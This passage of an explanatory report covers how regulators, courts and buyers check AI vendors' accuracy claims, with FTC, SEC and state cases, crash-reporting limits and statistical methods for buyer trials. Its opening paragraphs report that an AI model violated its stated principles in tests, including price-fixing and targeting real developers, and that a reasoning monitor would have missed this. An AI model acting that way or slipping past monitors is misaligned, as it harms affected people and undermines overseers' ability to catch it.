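The reply is weaker for Mythos 5's customers. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers the model only by invitation, for defensive security work, and without the classifiers built into Fable 5. These customers therefore use the model in conditions closer to those of AISI's test than the public does. The price-fixing result also suggests that the model can reason its way into violating its stated principles in tasks unrelated to hacking, though that result also came from a test.

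A company also cannot count on its other safeguards to catch every case. Anthropic found that a monitor which reads the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident the company studied, because the reasoning made it look as if nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably in tests. The company wrote that Claude should behave appropriately even when other safeguards fail.

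## What regulators and courts require behind a claim

Anthropic explained its models' misconduct before testing the explanation. American advertising law, by contrast, requires a seller to have evidence, which lawyers call substantiation, before making a factual claim. The rule applies only to factual claims, so a company that makes none about its software needs no evidence under it. Other laws require evidence before anyone may use a product, whatever the seller says about it.

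### The reasonable-basis rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices (FTC, 1983). The FTC (1984) said that buyers assume a seller has good reason to believe its objective claims, and that fewer would rely on those claims if they knew otherwise. A seller who makes such a claim without a "reasonable basis" therefore breaks the law, even if the claim turns out to be true.

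Evidence gathered after a claim is made does not undo the violation, but the FTC may consider it when deciding whether a case is worth bringing, whether gaps in the earlier evidence mattered, and how strict an order to impose.

How much evidence a seller needs depends partly on the advertisement's wording. If it contains a phrase such as "tests prove", the seller must have those tests. Otherwise the FTC considers six factors: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of obtaining evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable. The agency gave no formula for combining them. A false claim about a sepsis alarm can lead to patients' deaths, so its seller needs much stronger evidence than the seller of an app that sorts holiday photos.

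Regulators and courts can require less evidence when testing is expensive, but a seller can also avoid the expense by making a narrower claim. Cruise could not have driven the 250 million miles needed to support a claim about deaths, but it had driven enough to support one about minor collisions.

Sellers must also support any reasonable interpretation of their words, including one they did not intend. Under this rule, LexisNexis could not rely on its narrow reading of "hallucination-free" if lawyers reasonably took the phrase to cover false statements about real cases.

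### Workado, IntelliVision and Evolv

Workado sold software that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The company claimed over 98% accuracy "across all types of text", according to the Federal Register (2025). In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found the software 53% accurate on general-purpose text.

The FTC alleged that the company had trained or tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing. Even if the model did score highly on student essays, that score could not support a claim about blog posts. A test on only 1,000 randomly chosen general texts would have measured an accuracy near 53% to within about three percentage points.

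The FTC later finalized its order, which requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence when it makes any claim about how well its detectors work. Workado must also keep that evidence, notify customers and report on its compliance. The announced terms included no fine, but each future violation could cost up to $53,088.

IntelliVision sold face-recognition software for home security systems. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for its claim of "zero gender or racial bias", and that its claim to have one of the highest accuracy rates on the market was false or misleading. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reported that test results from NIST, the US standards institute, also undermined the company's claims. IntelliVision had advertised that its software was trained on millions of faces,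 but the FTC said the company had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images.

No finite test can prove that bias is exactly zero. Even if the software made no mistakes on 3,000 faces from each group, the true error rate for any one group could be as high as 1 in 1,000, so the rates could still differ slightly between groups. IntelliVision could have reported the error rate for each group and the number of faces tested.

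Evolv sold AI weapons scanners to more than 800 schools. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised the scanners as able to detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. After school officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate rose to 50%. As with the sepsis alert threshold, a setting that catches more true cases also produces more false alarms, so Evolv needed evidence that a single setting could both detect all weapons and ignore harmless items.

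The settlement let some schools cancel contracts that would have bound them for years. The BBC, whose investigations had earlier contradicted Evolv's claims, reported that the company admitted no wrongdoing. All three companies settled, so no court tested the FTC's evidence at trial.

### What the FTC did in 2026

The FTC began 2026 with a narrower approach. In December 2025 it cancelled its order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) explains that the agency did so because it had not alleged that Rytr itself deceived anyone or knew that its users would. The agency concluded that restricting a tool because someone might misuse it would burden innovation without helping consumers.

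The FTC continued to pursue companies over their own claims. In March it settled with Air AI, which it had accused of misleading small businesses about earnings and refunds. The settlement included an $18 million judgment, but the company and its operators owed only $50,000 because they could not afford the full amount, CFO Dive reported.

In May the FTC accused Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms of inventing an AI product. The companies had allegedly told customers that "Active Listening" picked up conversations from smart devices and used them to target advertisements. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data, and the companies were reselling email lists at a large markup. The FTC (2026) finalized the settlement in August, with payments totalling $930,000.

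DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts this as the agency's thirteenth case since 2024 over false or unsupported AI claims. Seven of the latest eight concerned claims made to other businesses, so the rule can also help organisations such as hospitals and law firms. But DLA Piper points out that the FTC would have struggled to get customers' money back without a settlement, because it would have needed a final order from its own proceedings and then a second case in federal court.

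In July the FTC proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI systems. DiResta explains that, under the proposal, a wrong answer would not in itself be deceptive, but a company could deceive users by misstating how likely wrong answers are or by steering answers toward an undisclosed goal. A disclosure hidden in the terms of service would not be enough.

The proposal also targets state laws. The FTC argued that Colorado's AI law appears to force companies to alter their models' answers for ideological reasons, and that federal law overrides it where the two conflict. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". The part about error rates does not depend on that dispute, because a company's error rate can be measured whatever one thinks of Colorado's law. Public comments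 closed on 31 July.

### Claims made to investors

Securities law separately protects investors. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) announced a settlement with Delphia, an investment adviser in Toronto. Delphia had claimed that clients' data made its AI better at predicting "which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC found that Delphia lacked the AI capabilities it claimed and had made false and misleading statements from 2019 to 2023.

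One rule Delphia broke prohibits registered advisers from publishing advertisements with an untrue statement of material fact, meaning a fact that would matter to a client's decision. The company had already tried to fix its marketing and hired two outside compliance firms, but Thomson Reuters reported that some misleading statements continued until August 2023. Delphia paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

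The SEC brought its AI cases under existing law. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* describes them as familiar fraud theories applied to a new class of companies. Delphia was a relatively simple case, because the SEC only had to show that the advertised technology did not exist. The K1 trading system did exist, so proving that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do would have required evidence about the system's tests.

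### Fact, opinion and sales talk

Private investors who sue for fraud usually have to show that a statement was false and that the company knew this or was reckless about it. They must first show that it was a statement of fact, because courts dismiss claims over puffery (sales talk).

Investors sued the lending company Upstart over claims about its AI model. The court considered Upstart's description of the model as a "fairly magical thing" too vague to verify. But according to Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI’s Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies*, it held that investors could sue over the claim that the model had a "significant advantage" over those based on FICO scores, the standard American credit ratings. That claim can be tested by comparing both models' predictions with the loans that borrowers repaid. Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Loses Bid to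 Escape Investors’ AI Suit* (2023) reported that the judge let the case proceed in September 2023 without deciding whether the claim was false.

Wording a claim as an opinion can help protect a company, but not always. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) reports that a court dismissed investors' claims against the software company GitLab partly because the company had used phrases such as "we believe". The investors also relied on three former employees who could not name any feature that had underperformed. In *Omnicare* (2015), however, the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion.

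These distinctions can lead a court to treat two statements differently even when they mean roughly the same thing. Investors in General Motors challenged statements that Cruise's cars were "fully driverless" and had reached "Level 4 autonomy", an engineering term for a car that drives itself under set conditions. The court dismissed the claim about "fully driverless" but let the one about "Level 4 autonomy" continue, because it could not yet judge whether the cars met the engineering criteria. Pao and colleagues expect companies to respond with broader, less precise descriptions. If they do, the law would be discouraging the specific statements that outsiders can check.

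Exact wording also decided a case about Tesla. In December 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit over statements made between 2019 and 2023. The court found that Elon Musk had claimed only that people drive more safely with the help of Tesla's driving technology, not that the technology drives more safely than people. Tesla had also warned that the work was difficult, which weakened the argument that it had missed its deadlines dishonestly. The ruling does not cover the "10x safer" claim of July 2025.

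Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) reported on a ruling by Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many American business disputes. The court ruled that a company may be liable for fraud if it attracts investment by falsely presenting its AI as a working product.

### Evidence before use, or action afterwards

The rules so far apply when a company makes a claim. Some regulators also decide whether it may sell the product at all.

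| Regime | Before use | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | The regulator reviews many devices but exempts others | Recalls and reports of harm |
| European vehicles | A national authority approves each type | Checks and recalls |
| US vehicles | The manufacturer certifies its own cars | Investigations and recalls |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider documents and declares accuracy, and usually assesses itself | Market surveillance and fines |

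In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration requires evidence of safety and effectiveness for the riskiest medical devices. Most moderate-risk devices need only be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and showing this may not require a clinical trial. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must let them review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on those recommendations. A doctor can check a recommendation that cites a guideline more easily than a score that combines dozens of inputs. Hospitals therefore cannot assume that the regulator has examined every prediction tool they buy.

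European authorities test vehicles before sale. The Dutch authority tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving for more than 18 months. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, most of which regulators wrote for cars with human drivers, and NHTSA steps in if it finds a defect. Waymo could therefore install its August 2025 software without federal approval. NHTSA opened its investigation 25 days after the first school-bus violation Waymo knows of. States can add their own conditions, and California used its permit system to take Cruise's driverless cars off the road.

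Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state each system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The high-risk list includes systems that help judges research the law, but not those sold to private lawyers. This duty would not have prevented the problem with Epic's sepsis predictor. Its information sheet gave an AUC, but hospitals also needed to know how Epic had defined sepsis and its onset.

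The Act's rules were originally due to apply to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit each year and publish the report, though they may remove confidential information. The auditors check whether a platform has met its legal duties, including its duty to assess and reduce risks to children. Their task is broader than EY's check of Meta's calculations, and the public can see more of the result than it apparently will under Meta's settlement with the American states.

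The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, with protection for trade secrets, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. Companies will have a strong reason to keep good test records. The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not have helped K1's investor.

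### Why federal crash reports cannot verify a safety claim

NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, but not how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates from the reports alone. Two senators pointed out in a June 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office that the reports also omit dangerous behaviour that causes no crash, such as passing a stopped school bus.

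NHTSA describes the system as an early warning of defects rather than a way to compare companies. It can serve that purpose without mileage data, since a single report can reveal a serious fault, as a full report of Cruise's dragging crash would have. But companies advertise crash rates, and NHTSA does not require them to have those rates independently checked. The senators asked NHTSA to collect mileage, fleet size, road type and the data behind public safety claims. They also objected that Tesla is the only company that routinely withholds crash details as confidential business information.

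Adding mileage would not be enough, because the reports also include many minor incidents. Teoh and colleagues had to read every description to find the 22% of driverless-car crashes that were, or might have been, serious enough for a human driver to report to the police. Comparing the raw count with police records would therefore make driverless cars look about 4.5 times as dangerous as they should.

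The descriptions also showed which vehicle hit the other. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. Teoh and colleagues call reading the descriptions by hand unsustainable as fleets grow, and Waymo's driverless mileage is already more than five times what it was in their study. If companies recorded each crash's severity and type in standard categories, researchers could calculate comparable rates much faster, though someone would still have to check that the companies had chosen the right categories.

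### Outside assessors and the White House Accord

Developers of the most advanced AI models have begun to let outsiders examine their work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given access similar to its employees' to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

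OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes the company's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Without a veto, a company cannot suppress a poor result, as vendors could by withdrawing from Vals AI's tests. It can still hide bad results through redactions, unless the assessors may say that a redaction affects their conclusions. The comparison with banks is also limited, because bank examiners have legal powers, while these assessors depend on the company's continued consent.

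The federal government has also sought outside checks. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards. An audit of internal controls may show only that a company follows its own procedures, not that its models are safe.

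### Arguments over evidence before release

The strongest reason to require evidence before release is that some harm is irreversible and falls on people who never chose the product. The FTC's settlement let schools cancel their contracts with Evolv, but only after a student had been stabbed. Buyers can't easily protect themselves, because the vendor usually has the best data.

Opponents of these requirements object to the cost of testing. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, argues in *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* that regulators should weigh the harm of a false claim against the value of a true one, case by case. Its example is health claims for breakfast cereals, which proved useful and would have done little harm if wrong. By the same reasoning, claims about a sepsis alarm or a driverless car need much stronger evidence than claims about cereal. Cost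 is also a weak objection when the test is simple, such as running a text detector on ordinary web pages.

Delay is a more serious objection. By Waymo's own figures, its cars have had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have. A regulator that had demanded proof about deaths before allowing commercial service might have prevented that benefit, because no company could realistically have driven the necessary miles first. A gradual release avoids some of this delay: the regulator allows a small fleet, collects crash and mileage data, and expands the permit if the results are good. This works only if companies report failures honestly, and Cruise did not.

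Frequent updates make approval harder still. If OpenAI had needed months of review for every change to ChatGPT, it could not have withdrawn the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. American medical device law partly solves this problem by letting a manufacturer ask the regulator to approve a plan for future changes, including how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one.

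Companies also argue that publishing evidence would expose trade secrets. This may be a good reason to withhold source code or training data, but it is a weak reason to withhold mileage, which Waymo publishes. A regulator or outside assessor can examine sensitive details in private. The public then has to trust that examiner, as it must trust the Dutch vehicle authority about Tesla's system.

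## How a buyer can test a vendor's claim

Regulators have not tested most AI products in the hospitals, law firms and city offices that use them. Buyers can do this testing themselves, and much of it is counting mistakes, which takes more patience than technical knowledge.

### Before the trial

The buyer first writes down the claim's five parts (measure, comparator, exposure, operating conditions and version) and asks the vendor to confirm the wording. The measure usually causes the most trouble. Scott's *When AI Performance Becomes a Legal Dispute* gives the hypothetical example of a clothing retailer that buys software to recommend sizes. The "correct size" could mean the one a customer is most likely to buy or the one they are most likely to keep. The retailer wants fewer returns, but a model trained to predict purchases may do so accurately without reducing them.

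The buyer then asks for the vendor's test data, the definitions behind it and a list of the cases the product got wrong. A vendor that has tested its product should have such a list. If privacy law prevents it from sharing the data, it can still say where the data came from and who labelled it.

If the software reports probabilities, the buyer should also ask whether they are calibrated. When a calibrated model gives a set of cases an 80% probability, about 80% of them turn out to be true. Scott points out that a model can rank the options well and still overstate its confidence.

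### A silent trial with a fixed pass mark

Next, the buyer runs the software on real cases as they arrive, alongside current practice, but doesn't show staff its output. That way, bad advice can't hurt anyone and the alerts can't influence the outcomes they are supposed to predict. Before relying on the alerts, other large hospitals could have tested Epic's predictor on their own patients, as Michigan's researchers did.

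*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, by the White House budget director (Vought, 2025), requires US federal agencies to use test data they have defined themselves. The data should be as close as possible to what the system will process in use, and the vendor should not have access to it, since a vendor that knows the test can tune its product to pass. If the software runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor will receive the inputs, but the buyer can still withhold the correct answers and forbid the vendor to train on the inputs.

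Before seeing any results, the buyer sets the pass mark and decides what happens if the product fails. Otherwise, people who have spent months on the project will be tempted to lower the mark.

### What 100 true cases can show

Suppose a vendor claims that its tool catches 80% of true cases, but in a trial it catches 60 of 100. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the tool's sensitivity at this site is probably between 50% and 70%. This rules out the claimed 80%, since a tool with that sensitivity would catch 60 or fewer of 100 true cases only about four times in a million.

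The sample has to include 100 true cases of sepsis. If 7% of hospital stays involve sepsis, as at Michigan, the hospital must follow about 1,500 stays to find that many. A smaller trial may be inconclusive. If the tool caught 12 of 20 cases, its measured sensitivity would also be 60%, but the confidence interval would run from 36% to 81%, so the vendor's claim could still be true.

If the tool catches 80 of 100 cases, its true sensitivity could still be anywhere from 71% to 87%, so the buyer has to choose a pass mark that balances two mistakes. If the buyer requires at least 73 of 100, there is about a 3% chance of wrongly rejecting a tool whose true sensitivity is 80%, and about a 30% chance of accepting one whose true sensitivity is only 70%. Testing on more cases can reduce both risks.

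An overall score can also hide a group for which the tool fails. A tool that is right in 95% of 900 easy cases and 45% of 100 hard ones is right in 90% of all cases. The buyer should list the groups and conditions that worry it most, such as night shifts or rare illnesses, and collect enough cases of each. A trial with 100 true cases may include only 20 from the group that matters most, which is too few, as the example of 12 out of 20 shows.

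The buyer should run its existing method on the same cases as the vendor's tool. A tool that catches 60% may be worth buying if staff now catch 40%, provided it doesn't raise more false alarms than they can check.

A silent trial can't show whether people would act on the software's advice, or whether the results would improve if they did. Scott recommends a randomised comparison to test both. Customers who consult a sizing tool may be harder to fit than those who don't, so a high return rate among them is weak evidence that the tool doesn't work. If the retailer offers the tool to a random half of its customers, it can fairly compare return rates between the two halves.

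### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Some vendors claim error rates so low that an ordinary buyer can't confirm them. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' condition and treatment for staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. To support that figure by the rule of three, a tester would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, the work would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one full-time reviewer. A single severe error would raise the number needed to about 474,000.

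Casting doubt on such a claim takes far less work. If the true rate were one in 100,000, a tester who checked 10,000 summaries would find two or more severe errors only about once in 200 tries. A group of hospitals could run that test, which would take about 830 hours. They would first have to agree with the vendor on what "severe" means.

In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced that the state had investigated Pieces, a company that supplied software to at least four major Texas hospitals. The state concluded that the company's error-rate figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals, but it did not announce an error rate of its own.

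According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces agreed to explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. It may not make unsubstantiated claims about accuracy or testing. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable risks and give them what they need to watch for patterns of inaccuracy. Rangel (2024) adds in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* that the terms run through 2029 and that the state will monitor compliance periodically.

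Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that Pieces paid no penalty and denied breaking the law or misstating its hallucination rate. The company called the state's press release a misrepresentation of the agreement and told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing". No court ruled on the dispute, so the case is not a documented failure.

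By the time of the settlement, Pieces Technologies had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, enough to test its claim. But only summaries that a qualified person has checked for severe errors count toward the 300,000, because a busy doctor may not notice or report a mistake. Earlier, when the company announced its millionth summary, its chief executive said it was "on track" for less than one severe error per million. To support that rate, reviewers would have had to check about three million summaries, three times as many as the software had written.

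Kelley Drye suggests that other buyers turn the settlement's terms into questions for their own vendors. The most useful question is probably how many outputs someone has checked and who checked them.

### Toronto's beach predictor

A buyer has to keep checking a system's accuracy after launch, because conditions change and vendors update their software. In the summer of 2022 Toronto's public health department used a machine-learning model to decide each day whether two beaches were safe for swimming. Laboratory tests for *E. coli* take up to 24 hours, so the city had relied on the previous day's samples. Cann Forecast, a Montreal start-up, supplied the model for C$30,000 and advertised predictions that were "90% accurate on average". The city did not invite competing bids because it knew of no other vendor.

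The advertised average accuracy was of little use to Toronto. A model can easily reach high accuracy at beaches where unsafe days are rare, but the city used this one at the two beaches with the most frequent contamination.

The Information's *Toronto Tapped Artificial Intelligence to Warn Swimmers. The Experiment Failed* (2022) compared the forecasts for Sunnyside beach with the laboratory results. The department confirmed the figures.

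| Method at Sunnyside Beach | Unsafe days caught | Unsafe days missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cann Forecast's model | 19 | 31 |
| Previous day's sample | 27 | 23 |

The model's sensitivity was 38%. Even if it classified all 44 safe days correctly, its accuracy was only 67%. The old method was poor too, and with only 50 unsafe days, luck may explain some of the gap between the two methods. But the results do not support the department's statement in August that the model was "a significant improvement".

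AI as Normal Technology's *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* blames officials for never checking the model's performance during the summer. The Toronto Star's *Safe for swimming?* (2022) reports that the department had planned to evaluate it after the season. An earlier check would have taken almost no extra work, because the city was still testing the water every day. Isabel Fleisher of Swim Drink Fish, a water-monitoring group, did such a check with a spreadsheet and had found 30 wrong predictions by early August. She says a manager acknowledged problems with the model in July.

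Five days after the *Star* published Fleisher's findings, the department discovered that the model had been using faulty weather data for Sunnyside. That season's results therefore don't show how well the model would have worked with correct data.

Before the launch, Toronto could have agreed to go back to the old method if the model made six or more mistakes in 20 days. A model that is 90% accurate will make that many only about 1% of the time. At Sunnyside the model was wrong on at least a third of all days, so the rule would have had a better than even chance of ending its use there within three weeks.

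The department said that staff reviewed each forecast and made the final decision, but the flags at the two beaches never differed from the model's predictions. Human review adds protection only if the reviewers sometimes disagree with the software, so a buyer should record how often they disagree and who was right. The city went back to laboratory testing in 2023 and, according to the City of Toronto's *About Beach Water Quality*, hoped to have an improved model running by the summer of 2025.

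Another Ontario authority, the Windsor-Essex County Health Unit, checked its model more carefully. Its *2025 Predictive Modeling Program Evaluation* (2026) compared 55 predictions with water samples. A beach closed because of its weekly samples stayed closed whatever the model predicted.

The unit's headline result was that 93% of the predictions had "moderate or optimal validity", but only 38% matched the correct risk level. Most of the others were one level off. The published criteria don't cover one of the more worrying errors, a prediction of low risk for water that needed a warning. A buyer should decide before the trial whether near misses count as correct, and should count near misses that could make someone ill separately from those that only keep people out of clean water.

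### Terms to put in the contract

A buyer needs the vendor's cooperation for most of these tests and has the most power to demand it before signing. The first step is to agree on a warranty tied to a defined measure. For a sepsis predictor, the vendor could promise that version 5 will catch at least 75% of cases under a named definition before the first treatment order, with no more than eight alerts per case, measured each quarter on the hospital's own patients. As Scott notes, a promise of "accurate recommendations" specifies neither the outcome nor an acceptable error rate.

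A vendor's standard terms can cancel that promise by supplying the software "as is", capping damages at the fees paid, or stating that the written contract replaces everything the salespeople said. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told The Information that vendors sell tools on the promise of full automation, then "retreat to the fine print" when problems appear. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause from the agency that buys for much of the US government, would override any conflicting vendor terms. The table compares other parts of that draft with Vought's memo.

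| Subject | Vought's memo, 2025 | GSA's draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Vendors must give agencies access and time for independent tests | Agencies may run their own automated tests at any time |
| Sharing results | Contracts may not stop agencies from disclosing results internally | Agencies own their test data and methods |
| Updates | Agencies should consider requiring notice of new features | Agencies get 30 days to try a major new version before the old one goes |
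| Incidents | No specific deadline | Vendors must report security incidents within 72 hours |
| Remedies | Encourages a return to the old version if the new one fails | Agencies may suspend use until the vendor fixes the problem |

In June, GSA narrowed the draft clause to contracts in which a language model processes government data (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026). The final clause took effect on 19 October (Robles, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, 2026). Zava writes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026) that the clause combines notice of model changes with access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer. Zava recommends that private buyers copy this structure, though few have GSA's bargaining power.

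Thirty days may be too short, because a hospital with 300 stays a month would see about 20 sepsis cases, too few to distinguish a sensitivity of 60% from one of 80%. The hospital should therefore keep a set of past cases with known outcomes and run each new version on all of them. The draft also asked vendors only for "reasonable effort" to provide the 30 days, and a private buyer should try to remove that phrase.

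The notice provisions also have gaps. The draft gave vendors seven days to report a change that made answers less truthful or weakened safety limits. That period began when the vendor identified the change, which could already be in use by then. The draft's 72-hour rule relied on a federal definition of security incidents, so a buyer worried about wrong answers should write its own definition of an incident, such as any severe error that reaches a patient's record.

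Vought's memo protects disclosure only within the government. A buyer should also ask for the right to share its results with other customers and the public, or each customer may have to discover the same fault separately. A vendor can reasonably ask to see the results first and correct mistakes, but it should not have a veto.

A right to suspend use is a weak remedy if the buyer must keep paying. Schools that had bought Evolv's scanners needed the FTC's settlement to get out of long contracts. A buyer can instead ask for refunds when the software performs below the agreed level, the right to leave without a fee, and use of the previous version while the vendor fixes the new one. Under the GSA draft, the vendor had to pay for removing a system only if the agency ended the contract over a breach of the clause's "unbiased AI principles", which require truthful answers to factual questions.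 The June revision capped the vendor's removal costs and gave vendors a chance to fix problems before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

For riskier systems, the Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026) recommends independent validation of the vendor's performance claims, success criteria for the pilot, and audit rights for outside experts. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* lists model clauses from the EU, the Australian government and others. It warns that unrealistic demands about accuracy or transparency can prolong or wreck negotiations, and that even a strict contract can't remove every risk.

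### What small buyers cannot do alone

Customers without their own experts can still catch common errors in prediction tools. Fleisher found Toronto's with a spreadsheet, so AI as Normal Technology is too pessimistic about such errors when it argues that these customers buy "on faith". But a small clinic can't collect 100 sepsis cases in a reasonable time, read 300,000 summaries or persuade a large vendor to rewrite its contract. Large buyers struggle too. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes monitoring performance as a long-standing challenge in government purchasing.

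Small buyers can pool their cases. Ten clinics with ten true cases each have the 100 needed to test a claim of 80% sensitivity, if they use the same definitions and software version. Thirty hospitals that each checked 10,000 summaries could together test Pieces' claim. The software may still fail at one site even if the pooled result is good. Epic's first model, for example, did worse in some hospitals than in others. Each buyer should therefore watch its own results after launch.

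A larger public body can also do the work for smaller ones. The Windsor-Essex health unit built the beach model, trained local staff, supplied the equipment and ran the evaluation. Towns only had to measure the water's cloudiness and temperature each day. Even so, two of the three beach operators that answered its survey were unsure whether they could continue, mainly because of limited staff and resources. The Open Contracting Partnership (2026) recommends that public buyers in the United States use contracts already negotiated by GSA or NASPO, a purchasing organisation for the states.

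Vought's memo ordered GSA to build an online library of tools and contract language for buying AI, but only federal agencies can use it. If GSA opened the non-confidential parts to towns, schools and hospitals, many of them would no longer have to start with the vendor's terms.

An insurer that covers hundreds of clinics against errors by AI software could also pay for one thorough test, much as American car insurers funded the study of Waymo's crashes, and charge more to cover products that fail it. It would have its own money at stake and would see claims from many customers. But it would learn only about harms that lead to claims, and a swimmer who catches a stomach bug at a city beach is unlikely to file one.
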